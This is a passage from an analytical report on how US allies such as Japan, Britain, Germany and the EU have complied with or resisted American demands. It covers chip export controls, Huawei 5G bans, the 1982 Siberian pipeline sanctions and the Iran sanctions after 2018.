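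Jiji Press's *Japan's Tighter Semiconductor Export Controls to Take Effect in July* (2023) reported that Japan had aligned itself with the United States. CISTEC welcomed the measure but told the ministry it was somewhat puzzled by the gap between the official explanation and the idea of cooperation among like-minded countries.

Tokyo had a practical reason to play down Washington's role. Foreign Minister Yoshimasa Hayashi was due to visit China the day after the announcement, the first visit by a Japanese foreign minister in more than three years. Admitting that Japan had acted at American request would have made his task harder.

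Japan may still have supported the policy, even if the account of the coordination was false. In June 2021, 16 months before the American chip rules, an advisory panel to METI recommended export controls agreed among small groups of countries that owned a technology and shared the same aims. CISTEC regarded the 23 items as a first step towards carrying out that recommendation. Arab News Japan also cited China's growing military pressure on Taiwan as background to the measure.

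Japan had therefore been moving towards this kind of control before Washington asked for it. But the panel's recommendation did not settle which machines to restrict or when. The American rules and the talks that followed are the most likely explanation for the timing, and they probably influenced the choice of machines too.

### What Japan stood to lose

Japan depends on American forces for its defence, so losing their protection could do it very great harm. But none of the reporting on the 2023 talks describes an American threat to that protection. Tokyo may have considered the risk without anyone mentioning it, or it may have regarded limits on Chinese chipmaking as part of its own defence. Either motive would have led it to adopt the same controls.

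Japan's commercial exposure is easier to see. At the February press conference, a reporter said China accounted for 33% of overseas sales of Japanese chipmaking equipment in the 2021 financial year. The reporter also asked whether Japan was repeating the mistake of the 1980s, when the reporter believed a semiconductor agreement with the United States had crushed the Japanese industry.

Nishimura partly agreed about the past. He said that American disapproval of Japan's industrial policy had been one reason the government had not supported large investments, and that Japan's share of the market had fallen from 50% to about 10%. He also blamed Japanese companies for relying on closed, in-house development. But he concluded that Japan now needed to work with the United States and Europe. The government had set aside 1.3 trillion yen for semiconductors, including support for Rapidus, a new company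 meant to make the most advanced chips.

American cooperation with that plan could count as an inducement, v, in the decision rule. Nishimura did not present it as something given in return for export controls, and there may have been no such bargain. Still, Japan was rebuilding its chip industry with American partners, so it had more to lose from a quarrel with Washington than its current sales to China would suggest.

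The controls cost the industry little in the short run, and Japan, like the Netherlands, adopted its first restrictions without immediately losing the Chinese market. Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chipmaking equipment, got 43% of its sales from China in the quarter reported just before December 2023, up from 24% a year earlier, according to Fortune (2023). Chinese companies were buying many less advanced machines that the rules did not restrict. TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026) puts the share at 34.1% in the year to March 2026, still above the earlier 24%. These are shares of one company's total sales, so they do not show how much more it would have sold without the controls.

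The danger of Chinese retaliation was more serious. In 2010 China temporarily suspended exports of rare earths to Japan after a clash in disputed waters, which shook the Japanese electronics industry. *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls* (Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki, 2024) reports that in 2024 senior Chinese officials repeatedly threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota privately warned the government that China might cut off minerals that carmakers needed. The cost of compliance, c, could therefore fall largely on carmakers, which sold no chipmaking equipment.

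China has since taken harsher measures, but mainly in a dispute over Taiwan. Relations deteriorated in November 2025, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against the island. In June 2026 China put 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and another 20 on a watchlist, Hsiao (2026) reported in *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*. In September it began demanding deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of a Japanese chipmaking chemical, according to Chan and Yamaguchi (2026) in *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*.

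China imposed these measures after Japan's prime minister angered it by taking a position on Taiwan, so they should not be counted as retaliation for the 2023 controls. The prime minister's position supports the view that Tokyo's fear of China is its own, but it is weaker evidence of Japan's motives in 2023, when a different prime minister was in office.

### Requests after 2023

Washington wanted Japan to go beyond the 23 items and align fully with the American rules. It especially wanted Japan to stop Tokyo Electron from repairing restricted machines already in China. During 2024, it also asked Japan to match new controls that the United States was preparing.

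American officials pressured Japan but also worked with it on a plan to secure supplies of critical minerals, which would have reduced the damage from Chinese retaliation. Leonard and colleagues reported that by September the officials had not carried out their threat to use the foreign direct product rule, but a senior official would not rule it out.

In a letter of 15 October 2024, the leading Republican and Democrat on the House China committee warned Japan's ambassador that the United States might impose its own restrictions on Japanese companies if Japan did not act. They also raised the possibility of denying American semiconductor subsidies to toolmakers that sold to China, according to The Japan Times (2024).

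The American rule of 2 December 2024 exempted Japan, like the Netherlands, from some of its licence requirements. According to *What Is the MATCH Act?* (Hamamoto 2026), the exemption covered 33 countries, and the Bureau of Industry and Security justified it by their membership of multilateral export control groups and their legal authority to control key tools. Most of those countries had made no comparable bargain over chipmaking machines, so the exemption does not appear to have been a reward for Japanese concessions. It was still valuable to Japan, which had far more trade at stake than most of the others, and it gave Tokyo a reason to keep its own controls credible.

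Japan published its next large set of proposals the following month. Market Access Map, a trade database, counted 21 additions, including equipment for advanced semiconductors and quantum computing. CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2025) noted tighter restrictions on testing and measuring equipment, design software, materials and chips. The changes took effect on 28 May 2025, 177 days after the American rule, which happens to match the interval between the January 2023 understanding and Japan's first controls. The order of events suggests American influence, but the available evidence does not show which additions Washington requested.

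Japan also revised its catch-all controls in October 2025 and in February 2026 added a rule on equipment containing certain programmable chips. Hamamoto, who runs a company that sells export control software, found no newer change to the system as of 6 November 2026.

Servicing remained the main exception. ChinaTalk reported in 2026 that Japanese companies could still maintain machines in Chinese factories, including models whose sale Japan would now restrict. Tokyo has some legal authority over this work, because the 2023 rules require licences for technology used to operate the listed machines. Continued servicing therefore seems at least partly a policy choice. Servicing is also a valuable business. Tokyo Electron earned 626 billion yen worldwide from parts, maintenance and upgrades in the year to March 2026.

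### A quieter response to the MATCH Act

The MATCH Act puts that choice at risk. It would impose American controls on allied equipment if allies did not adopt equivalent ones in time. The Senate version would give allies 150 days, and the version a House committee approved would give them 240. At the pace of its earlier changes, Japan would miss the shorter deadline but meet the longer one.

The first version of the bill posed a greater threat to Tokyo Electron because it would have banned all sales to China of cryogenic etching machines, which cut deep, narrow structures at very low temperatures. The House committee dropped that ban after equipment suppliers objected. It kept the restrictions on immersion lithography and on servicing at advanced Chinese factories, so the bill would still affect both Tokyo Electron and Nikon.

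The Dutch prime minister and parliament both wrote to Congress to oppose the bill, but the Japanese government is not known to have made a comparable public protest. In July, TrendForce considered it an open question whether Japan would be willing to adopt the same factory lists and servicing limits.

Commercial interest alone does not explain Japan's muted response. China provided about a third of Tokyo Electron's sales in its last financial year, while ASML expected about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from there. Japan may be more afraid of offending Washington because it depends more on American protection, especially during its dispute with China over Taiwan. It may also find the bill less objectionable, or prefer to negotiate in private. Its silence is consistent with all of these explanations, so it is poor evidence of either agreement or submission.

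### How much choice Japan had

Writing its own rules gave Japan real influence over the controls. It decided which machines to list, avoided naming China and kept the power to approve exports. It also continued to allow servicing for at least two years after Washington began pressing it to stop. American officials kept asking for most of what Japan had left out, so the United States had not been happy to concede these points from the start.

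The decision rule helps explain why such partial compliance is attractive. Suppose full compliance would do Japan 10 units of harm, American punishment would do an expected 8, and Washington cannot get the result alone. Japan would refuse an all-or-nothing demand. If a narrower measure would do only 6 units of harm and is enough to prevent the punishment, Japan will adopt it. Japan then complies only if it can change the demand.

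The Japanese case is equally weak evidence that Tokyo would give in to any demand and that it could refuse one outright, because Japan never had to choose between adopting the full American rules and openly breaking with Washington. It could give the United States much of what it wanted, delay the rest and describe the result as its own policy. A demand to approve or block a single action would leave much less room for that approach.

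## Comparisons across many countries and surveys of opinion

Britain, the Netherlands and Japan all ended up close to Washington's position, so comparing them can't show what separates allies that comply from those that do not. Huawei is a better case for that comparison because the United States made roughly the same request to governments around the world and got very different answers.

### Seventy countries and one request

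Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen (2023), in *The US Way or Huawei?*, recorded where 70 countries with large or medium-sized economies stood on Huawei's 5G equipment as of 15 October 2021. They placed each country on a four-point scale, usually relying on three or four news articles.

| Score | Position on Huawei | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Full ban | 6 | Australia, Britain, Japan |
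| 3 | Considerable restrictions, or phone companies avoid it | 23 | Canada, Germany, the Netherlands |
| 2 | Open approach, with future use likely | 23 | Austria, Brazil, South Korea |
| 1 | Full use | 18 | Hungary, Saudi Arabia, Thailand |

More than two years into the American campaign against Huawei, 41 of the 70 countries were still broadly open to the company. The governments that might one day hold allied keys were much more receptive to Washington. Forethought's proposed coalition includes Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand, all of which scored 3 or 4.

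The researchers then used ordered logit regression, which estimates how much a characteristic raises or lowers a country's chance of falling into a higher category, without assuming that the categories are evenly spaced. They ran one model for each of the three theories they tested.

The first theory is that countries relying on American protection adopt American policies in return. The researchers measured this reliance by alliance status, the number of US troops in the country and the American share of its arms imports. The table shows the model's predictions when one of these measures changes and the others stay at their average.

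| Characteristic | Chance of full use | Chance of full ban |
|---|---|---|
| No US alliance | 40.7% | 2.1% |
| US alliance | 20.4% | 6.0% |
| Fewest US troops | 44.4% | 2.2% |
| Most US troops | 5.1% | 25.3% |
| No arms from the United States | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| Highest US share of arms imports | 7.5% | 18.1% |

Reliance on the United States makes unrestricted use of Huawei much less likely, but a full ban is still the exception. Even a country with the largest American garrison has only about a one in four chance of imposing one. Japan, Germany and South Korea, which host the most American troops, scored 4, 3 and 2 respectively. Alliance status was the weakest of the three measures, significant only at the 10% level. It is also loosely defined, covering NATO members, major non-NATO allies and countries Washington calls strategic partners.

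The second theory concerns Chinese power. A country that feels threatened by China might resist it or try to appease it, and Christie and colleagues allowed for either. Distance from Beijing made no clear difference, but countries with bigger economies and military budgets were more likely to reject Huawei. The researchers suggest that stronger countries can better withstand Chinese retaliation. However, richer countries can also more easily afford to buy from Ericsson or Nokia, and the model cannot separate the two explanations.

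Trade mattered least. Of the six trade measures, only the share of imports from China had a significant effect, with a higher share making a country more accepting of Huawei. Even that result is shaky, because the published standard error implies a far more certain effect than the text reports, and the trade model covers only 52 countries. The results table also lists five boundaries between categories, but a four-point scale has only three. Five would fit the six-point scale that the researchers used to check their findings, so the table may partly come from that version.

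Trade with the United States had no detectable effect, which counts against Hirschman's idea that a country gains political influence over those that depend on its market. But Washington's best-known threats over Huawei concerned intelligence sharing and military ties, so the result is weak evidence of how allies would respond to a president who threatened them with tariffs.

### Why protected countries complied

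A government with many American troops on its soil may have rejected Huawei because it feared losing them. Or it may have already distrusted China, and both rejected Huawei and welcomed the troops for that reason. Christie and colleagues' results fit both explanations equally well, because they did not measure how hard Washington pressed each country or what its government thought of Huawei beforehand.

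Because the researchers ran three separate models, their estimate for troops does not account for national wealth. Japan and Germany are rich and also host many US troops, so some of the apparent effect of protection may really be an effect of wealth. With only 70 countries, the researchers had good reason to keep each model small, but this makes the estimated size of the effects less reliable.

The scale also somewhat favours the theory about protection. A country could score 3 for signing a 5G security agreement with the United States, as Bulgaria did, and close partners are the most likely to sign such agreements. It could also score 3 because its phone companies had chosen Nokia or Ericsson, perhaps on price, even though that would not be compliance by the government.

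Still, the study avoids one problem with sanctions research such as Hufbauer's database, which starts from episodes in which one state used or threatened sanctions. The study's sample includes countries whether or not they ever quarrelled with Washington, so it picks up quiet compliance that journalists noticed.

A smaller comparison supports the explanation based on shared views. In *Decoupling from China*, a journal article listed by the research organisation RAND, Lee, Han and Zhu (2022) compared the three main American allies in Asia. Australia banned Huawei openly, before the United States did. Japan was just as decisive but kept a low profile, and South Korea's response was muted. The researchers attributed these differences to each government's own assessment of the security risks, not to diplomatic pressure from the Trump administration.

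This is a reasonable explanation of why the three differed. All three faced the same administration, so pressure could account for such different responses only if it varied a good deal between them. But pressure could still have moved all three in the same direction, and comparing their differences would not reveal that. An ally's own assessment may also depend on what American officials tell it. In Germany, for example, some of the intelligence that raised concern about Huawei came from the United States.

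### Bans without an announcement

Krolikowski and Hall (2023), in *Non-decision decisions in the Huawei 5G dilemma*, studied whether and how governments restricted Huawei. They compared Japan, Britain and Germany, which all faced American demands to exclude the company and had reason to fear Chinese retaliation if they complied.

They argued that all three responded with a "non-decision decision", by which they mean one where the government avoids an explicit, final or single choice between the options. It can deny having decided anything, blame the outcome on someone else, or split the decision into steps too small to attract much attention. The policy still changes, but neither Washington nor Beijing has an obvious act to punish.

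Japan did not openly state its decision to exclude Huawei. On 10 December 2018 the government announced that it would consider security risks as well as price in its own purchasing. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe said the aim was not to exclude any particular company. The main phone companies soon said they would not use Huawei in their 5G networks, although no one had publicly asked them to. On 14 December the communications ministry published its conditions for allocating 5G frequencies, in which it told companies to pay attention to the new purchasing policy and guard against supply chain risks.

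These conditions worked because the Japanese government allocates frequencies itself, whereas British and German companies bid for them at auction. SoftBank suffered most. It was the only large operator already using Huawei equipment in its 4G base stations, and its mobile business was about to sell shares to the public. NEC and Fujitsu, which had been minor suppliers, gained new business. In October 2019 Abe was still telling parliament that the policy was "not based on any demand from the United States". China did not put major pressure on Japan over the decision.

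Krolikowski and Hall argue that ministers deflected responsibility for Britain's 2020 reversal on Huawei by presenting it as the unavoidable result of an American rule. This fairly describes how ministers explained the ban, but it understates how much difference the rule made. Leaked minutes support the view that politics mattered too. Johnson's chief of staff, Eddie Lister, told a Huawei lobbyist in 2020 that there was "an American concern and a parliamentary concern".

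Germany divided its decision on Huawei into parts. In February 2019 the cabinet concluded that the company should not be excluded, and Chancellor Angela Merkel apparently held this view strongly. The national cyber security agency thought it could manage the risks, as its British counterpart did at the time. A leaked Deutsche Telekom document described a ban as "Armageddon" and estimated that replacing the company's Huawei equipment would take five years and cost €3 billion. China's ambassador threatened retaliation, and German carmakers had a great deal to lose because Audi and Mercedes were selling about a third of their cars in China.

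The opposition included the foreign ministry, the foreign intelligence service and many members of Merkel's own party. They worried about sabotage, espionage and depending too heavily on one country. In April 2021 parliament passed a law that allowed the government to judge suppliers on political grounds, such as whether a foreign state controlled them. Merkel had tried to keep this test out of the law. The law named no company, but it made Huawei's future in Germany much less certain.

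American pressure had mixed effects in this dispute. German officials took the threat to withhold intelligence seriously, but many people found the US ambassador's interventions heavy-handed. The United States had also used its technological position to spy on German officials, which made its warnings about Chinese espionage sound hypocritical. Merkel's government resisted an outright ban for more than two years, and the German parliament did more than the United States to force the change.

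Krolikowski and Hall chose these three cases to develop their idea, so the cases cannot show how common such behaviour is. The idea is also rather broad, since it covers governments that deny a decision, delay it or divide it up. But it does exclude some cases, such as Australia, which announced its ban openly. China responded with denunciations and cut its imports of Australian goods.

### Germany and the European Union up to 2026

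Germany has continued to tighten its policy in stages. In July 2024, after negotiating with each mobile operator, the German Federal Ministry of the Interior (2024) announced that the operators would have no components from Huawei or ZTE, another Chinese supplier, in their 5G core networks by the end of 2026. They would also replace the two companies' critical management systems in the rest of the network by the end of 2029. According to heise's *5G Security Network*, these systems control the network, and the government wanted that control in trustworthy hands.

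Under the agreement, Huawei's base stations could stay as long as another company supplied the critical functions for managing them. Chancellor Friedrich Merz went further on 13 November 2025, when he said that Germany would not allow Huawei in its future 6G networks (Trivium China, *Germany to ban Huawei gear in 6G networks*, 2025). A year later, Handelsblatt reported that the interior ministry was preparing to ban Chinese network technology (Telecompaper, *German Weekly*). Regulators were considering whether to classify 5G base stations as especially sensitive for the first time (Semlali, *L’Allemagne envisage d’élargir les restrictions visant les équipements chinois*, 2026). That classification could push Huawei out of the part of the network where it matters most commercially, about eight years after the German debate began.

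Spain and Germany are the two EU countries most exposed to Chinese suppliers, but Spain, unlike Germany, has decided to keep Huawei in its mobile networks, according to El Español's *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei* (2026). Both countries scored 3 in the 2021 data, which shows how quickly such scores can go out of date.

In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act to settle the question for the whole EU. Under the original plan, the Commission could designate a foreign country as a cyber security concern and classify suppliers controlled by that country as high-risk. Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) explains that these suppliers would automatically lose access to EU funding, standard-setting and public contracts. Companies in all critical sectors might also have to remove equipment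 they had lawfully bought from these suppliers.

The proposal gave mobile operators 36 months to remove risky equipment. EU governments wanted a more flexible deadline that took account of the level of risk and the available alternatives (Telecompaper, *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*). In June, several ministers said the rules on high-risk suppliers were still the most controversial part of the bill (Agence Europe, *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*). The European Parliament instead cut the deadline to two years, while Spain wanted four (El Español, *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo*, 2026). Seventeen telecoms chief executives, who had an obvious interest in a high estimate, warned that the rules could cost the industry up to €40 billion (Euronews, *European telecoms execs push back against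 planned Huawei crackdown*, 2026).

By the end of November, EU governments had reportedly abandoned the plan to designate countries. They feared economic retaliation from Beijing, according to *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026). Regulators would instead assess individual companies and keep the power to ban or remove dangerous equipment. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected that failing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's influence.

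This is much the same solution that Japan adopted in 2018, and it supports Krolikowski and Hall's prediction that such decisions would become more common. More European governments had probably come to share the American view of Huawei, though they still disagreed about how much Chinese retaliation to risk. Obedience to Washington would not easily explain the change, because in 2026 European governments were publicly opposing American export controls on ASML while Germany prepared tougher measures against Huawei.

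### Unable or unwilling to comply

An ally may also fail to comply because its laws don't allow it to, which an observer could easily mistake for independence. CSIS compared US allies' legal powers with four kinds of control that the United States uses on chips and AI.

| Kind of control | How the United States uses it | What allies can do |
|---|---|---|
| Listed goods | Requires licences for certain chips and machines | Generally add such goods to their own lists |
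| Named buyers | Restricts sales to companies on the Entity List | The EU has no equivalent; Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have narrower powers |
| Use of the goods | Restricts unlisted goods for advanced chip factories | Mostly limited to military uses and weapons of mass destruction |
| Services | Restricts Americans who support advanced chipmaking in China | Export laws limited to weapons of mass destruction |

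The first row is most relevant to the machines in the Dutch and Japanese cases. The Netherlands used an existing power under EU law to control unlisted goods for public security, and Japan also relied on an existing law. Both governments could therefore have acted sooner, and CSIS concluded that missing legal authority could not fully explain their hesitation. It left open whether poor American diplomacy or a lack of political will was to blame.

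The delay worked against Washington by giving Chinese companies time to buy equipment before the controls began. The Netherlands and Japan both announced their plans in March 2023, but Japan's controls did not take effect until late July and the Dutch ones until September. In June and July, Chinese companies spent $5 billion on imported chipmaking equipment, mostly from those two countries, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

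In the other three rows, the line between inability and unwillingness is less clear. American law on services had traditionally covered support for weapons of mass destruction too. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security decided that supporting advanced chip production in China could count as such support. Allies have chosen not to interpret their own laws so broadly, though some might need new legislation to do so. A determined government can sometimes use other laws, as South Korea and Taiwan have done to restrict some of their companies' or citizens' work for the Chinese chip industry.

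When an ally has the power to control exports and does not use it, the United States can impose controls itself, as it did with South Korea in December 2024. It extended the foreign direct product rule to South Korean chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and offered a possible exemption if Seoul adopted equivalent controls. South Korea could generally have put such goods on its own control list, so it looks more unwilling than unable, though it may simply have needed more time.

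A willing ally can also comply fully in formal terms and still deliver much less than the United States wanted if its rules don't apply abroad. In July 2019 Japan tightened its licensing of certain chipmaking chemicals for South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites, Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which Japanese law did not reach. In the same position, the United States would probably have used its extraterritorial rules to stop them.

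### What experts in allied countries thought

If allied elites already agreed with Washington about Huawei, US pressure is less necessary to explain their governments' policies. CSIS's *Over two-thirds of thought leaders in Asia and Europe favor banning Huawei* reports a survey of people CSIS considered influential in American allies and partners. The survey asked whether their country should keep Huawei out of its 5G market and whether it should keep selling telecoms components to Chinese companies. The results date from 2020 or soon after, since the summary describes Britain's plan for a 5G alliance of ten democracies as recent.

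| Respondents | Ban Huawei and stop component sales | Ban Huawei but continue sales | Total for a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies and partners in Asia and Europe | 30% | 37% | 67% |
| Australia, India and Japan | 44% | 41% | 85% |
| United States | 35% | 20% | 55% |

On these figures, experts in allied and partner countries were more likely than American experts to want Huawei out of their networks. The summary doesn't give the exact questions or the number of respondents in each country, so the 12-percentage-point gap may not mean much. The result does suggest that many influential people abroad did not need persuading, but the survey followed a long American campaign, and some of them may have formed their views because of it.

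British respondents were the least supportive of restrictions among the European countries surveyed, yet their government imposed one of only six full bans among the 70 countries that Christie and colleagues studied. This is consistent with the evidence that an American rule and a parliamentary rebellion changed British policy while many experts still thought the risk from Huawei was manageable. Italian respondents were unexpectedly strict, and 57% favoured a ban combined with continued component sales, although they were also the most inclined to stay neutral between the United States and China.

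Agreement about Huawei didn't extend to Washington's methods. Across the allies and partners, 65% of respondents thought multilateral agreements were the best way to deal with China on economic questions, and only 7% preferred unilateral measures. Support for such agreements was 79% in Germany, 75% in Japan and 74% in South Korea. These answers resemble the Dutch position in 2026, when ministers accepted the aim of American export controls but rejected compulsion.

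Supporting a ban on Huawei is also different from supporting one's government in a dispute with the United States. To test independence, a survey would have to describe an American demand that the ally's own experts considered wrong, name the likely punishment, and ask whether the government should still refuse. CSIS asked about China, not about defying Washington. It also surveyed influential people, whose views may be a poor guide to those of the voters who would live with the consequences of a refusal.

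### Where the numbers and the case histories disagree

The regressions and the case histories are fairly consistent on the importance of American military protection. Japan, which depends heavily on American forces, acted early on both Huawei and chipmaking machines. Both kinds of evidence also indicate that ordinary trade with the United States was not decisive, since there is little sign that hopes of a trade deal changed British policy.

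The studies disagree about what makes a government change its mind. Britain had practically the same alliance, American troops and arms suppliers in January and July 2020, but it reversed its policy on Huawei between those months. If Christie and colleagues had coded Britain in February 2020, it could not have scored 4. The characteristics they measured may identify which countries lean towards Washington, but can't explain when one of those countries complies with a US demand it had resisted.

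The regressions also have no measure of bypass. The US chip rule of May 2020 affected Huawei's products in every country at once, so it cannot explain why countries differed in 2021. It could still have moved many of them towards a ban, as it did in Britain, so a statistical comparison of countries could miss the most effective US measure.

The largest disagreement is about China. Exports to China had no detectable effect on a country's score, yet fear of Chinese retaliation is evident in the German debate, the EU's retreat in 2026 and Japan's refusal to name its target. Both could be true if this fear affected the form of a restriction more than whether a government adopted it, because the four-point scale would not record that difference. Australia's open ban and Japan's unannounced one both score 4, although Australia lost exports to China over its ban and Japan avoided a major dispute.

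## Demands that allies refused, and demands on their own laws

The clearest case of allies defeating an American extraterritorial control is probably from 1982. In June of that year, the United States barred European companies that had American owners or used American technology from selling certain machines to the Soviet Union. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy refused to enforce the ban, and President Ronald Reagan lifted it five months later. The United States now claims similar authority over chipmaking equipment under the foreign direct product rule.

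### The Siberian pipeline

The pipeline was to carry natural gas about 4,500 km from western Siberia to western Europe. Three European companies had agreed to supply the 125 gas turbines needed to pump the gas: John Brown in Scotland, AEG-Kanis in West Germany and Nuovo Pignone in Italy. All three built their turbines around rotors General Electric had designed.

The Reagan administration worried that the pipeline would earn Moscow hard currency and make western Europe dependent on Soviet gas. The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, replied that Siberian gas would meet less than 4% of its energy needs even at its peak in 1990. It also had jobs to protect. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that orders for this and other Soviet pipelines might reach $10 billion to $15 billion in the first half of the 1980s, which could make the difference between prosperity and recession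 for some European industries.

Poland's communist government imposed martial law on 13 December 1981, and Reagan held Moscow partly responsible. On 29 December he banned American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. General Electric had to stop sending rotors, but it had already delivered some, and the French company Alsthom-Atlantique held a licence to make more. European governments declined to impose their own bans.

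On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the American ban to foreign subsidiaries of US companies and to foreign companies that made equipment under US licences. The new rules applied even to contracts that the companies had already signed. The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982) described them as "sweeping extensions of US jurisdiction" that broke international law. According to the *Comments*, a company incorporated in Europe was subject to European law, and using American technology did not place it under US jurisdiction. On 12 August the European Community (1982) called on Washington to withdraw the sanctions.

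### How the four governments refused

Legal protests alone would not have put any turbines on ships, and each government found its own way to get the equipment delivered.

Britain used the Protection of Trading Interests Act, which Parliament had passed in 1980 mainly in response to American antitrust cases. The Act lets the trade secretary designate a foreign measure that applies outside the foreign country's territory and threatens British trade. The trade secretary can then forbid companies in Britain to comply with the measure, and companies that disobey can be fined. Lord Cockfield, the trade secretary, designated the American rules on 30 June 1982. On 2 August he ordered four companies, including John Brown, not to comply with them.

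France went further and used a 1959 law on requisitions to make a company deliver. Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, had stopped work on its compressors for the pipeline after the American ban. On 23 August the government ordered it to finish and ship them, and three left Le Havre on 26 August.

Italy and West Germany needed fewer legal measures. The Italian state owned Nuovo Pignone through the energy group ENI, so ministers could let it deliver. The West German government issued no order but made clear that it expected companies to honour their contracts.

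Sensor, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, cited the US ban when it refused to supply seismic equipment that a French customer had ordered for the Soviet Union. On 17 September the district court in The Hague found that the United States had no jurisdiction over the sale under international law, and told Sensor to deliver.

The United States punished the companies rather than their governments. On the day the ship left Le Havre, it cut Dresser France off from American goods and technology. It soon narrowed this penalty to oil and gas equipment, while denying that it was backing down, and then imposed the narrower penalty on John Brown, Nuovo Pignone and AEG-Kanis. *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the administration's toughness towards France.

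On 12 November, Reagan wrote to Thatcher and other leaders about ending the sanctions (Reagan 1982, *Reagan letter to Thatcher*). In a radio address the next day, he announced that he was lifting the ban, 148 days after he had extended it (Reagan 1982). He said the allies had agreed to sign no new Soviet gas contracts while they studied alternatives, to strengthen controls on strategic goods, and to watch lending to Moscow more closely. France promptly denied being party to any such agreement.

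George Shultz, the secretary of state, had told Reagan that the allies carefully avoided the subject of the pipeline sanctions during these talks, which let them feel they were not negotiating under duress. Washington got something in return for lifting the ban, but not what it had demanded. Siberian gas was reaching western Europe through the new pipeline by 1984.

### Why the refusal held

European governments controlled the shipments Washington wanted to stop, because the factories and docks were on their territory and an official could order a particular company to load particular machines onto a ship. The United States could delay the pipeline by withholding rotors but could not easily prevent it, because the designs and some of the parts were already in Europe. The chance of bypass (b in the decision rule) was therefore low. A company that needed a steady flow of American parts, as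 ASML does, would have been easier to stop.

The threat was also fairly weak, because losing access to American oil and gas equipment could hurt a turbine maker but did little harm to a national economy. American companies were losing business too. Richard Lesher, the head of the US Chamber of Commerce, criticised the measure in July as unilateral, extraterritorial and retroactive, according to a second brief from the Congressional Research Service (1982).

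Reagan had ended an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981, and he offered to extend the grain agreement weeks after he widened the pipeline ban. Europeans could reasonably ask why their factories should bear a cost that American farmers did not. Riddle, a website about Russian affairs, argues that the United States undermined its credibility by being reluctant to bear the costs itself.

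The allies' unity in refusing also mattered. Cogswell's *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo* described a major crisis between the United States and western Europe. Washington could not comfortably prolong the crisis, because it needed several of the same governments to accept new American nuclear missiles in 1983 despite large protests.

The case is some evidence against Drezner's theory that allies make significant concessions when threatened, though he also expected Washington to hold back when a dispute would hurt it nearly as much as the ally. The case fits Snyder's view of NATO's quarrels during the Cold War, but European governments may be less confident of American protection today than they were then.

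### Iran after 2018

European governments also refused to follow the United States on Iran, with much less effect. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran had limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions in two stages, on 7 August and 5 November. These sanctions included secondary sanctions, which threaten foreign companies with the loss of American business if they deal with Iran, even when the deal involves no American goods or people.

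Britain, France, Germany and the EU wanted to keep the agreement alive. The EU already had a blocking statute from 1996, which works somewhat like the British Act. It forbids European companies to comply with listed American sanctions unless the European Commission permits it, and lets them sue for losses the sanctions cause. A Commission update adding the restored Iran sanctions to the list took effect on 7 August.

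Most banks still would not handle Iranian payments, so Britain, France and Germany created a payment channel called INSTEX in January 2019. Suppose a German company sold medicine to Iran for €1 million and an Italian company bought Iranian pistachios for the same amount. Through INSTEX, the Italian company would pay the German company. A counterpart in Iran would arrange for the medicine's buyer to pay the pistachio grower, so no money would have to cross Iran's border. But INSTEX completed only one transaction, for medical goods in March 2020, and its shareholders decided to close it in 2023.

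European companies largely did what Washington wanted, and the EU's trade in goods with Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019. Total, the French oil company, left a large gas project in Iran after it failed to get an American waiver. It had said that US banks took part in more than 90% of its financing. SWIFT, the payments messaging system, suspended Iranian banks' access in November 2018, although European governments had wanted to preserve it. Farrell and Newman argue that SWIFT could serve as a chokepoint only while the United States and its allies agreed, which seems to overstate the allies' power in this case.

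The companies had much more to fear from the United States than from their own governments. In Germany, the maximum fine for breaking the blocking statute was €500,000. BNP Paribas, a French bank, had agreed in 2014 to pay the US government almost $9 billion for handling transactions that broke US sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba. If a bank earns 100 times as much from its dollar business as from Iran, a chance of just over 1% of losing the dollar business is enough to make it leave Iran.

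A company could also say that it was leaving Iran for commercial reasons, which its government would find hard to disprove. Even when the real reason was fairly obvious, judges had to consider how much the company might lose by obeying the statute. In December 2021 the EU's highest court ruled on a dispute between an Iranian bank and Telekom Deutschland, part of a group that made about half its sales in the United States. Telekom Deutschland had ended contracts for the bank's phone and internet services in Germany. The court confirmed that the statute bound the company, but told German judges to weigh the statute's purpose against the company's possible losses.

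A government can effectively refuse a US demand only if it controls the activity that the demand targets. In 1982 a government could get most of what it wanted by ordering a few manufacturers to deliver goods that they wanted to sell anyway. In 2018 European governments needed thousands of companies and banks to choose to keep trading with Iran. They could forbid those companies to obey Washington but not realistically force them to sign new contracts.

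This dispute ended in 2025, when Britain, France and Germany changed their policy and triggered the return of United Nations sanctions because they judged that Iran was breaking its nuclear commitments.

### Taxes on American technology companies

In the disputes over the pipeline, Huawei and chipmaking machines, Washington wanted its allies to act against a common adversary. Since 2025 it has also pressed them to change their own laws on American technology companies. Fear of China or the Soviet Union gives an ally no reason to comply with the newer demands, and only its own parliament or government can change its laws, so these disputes are closer to a test of independence.

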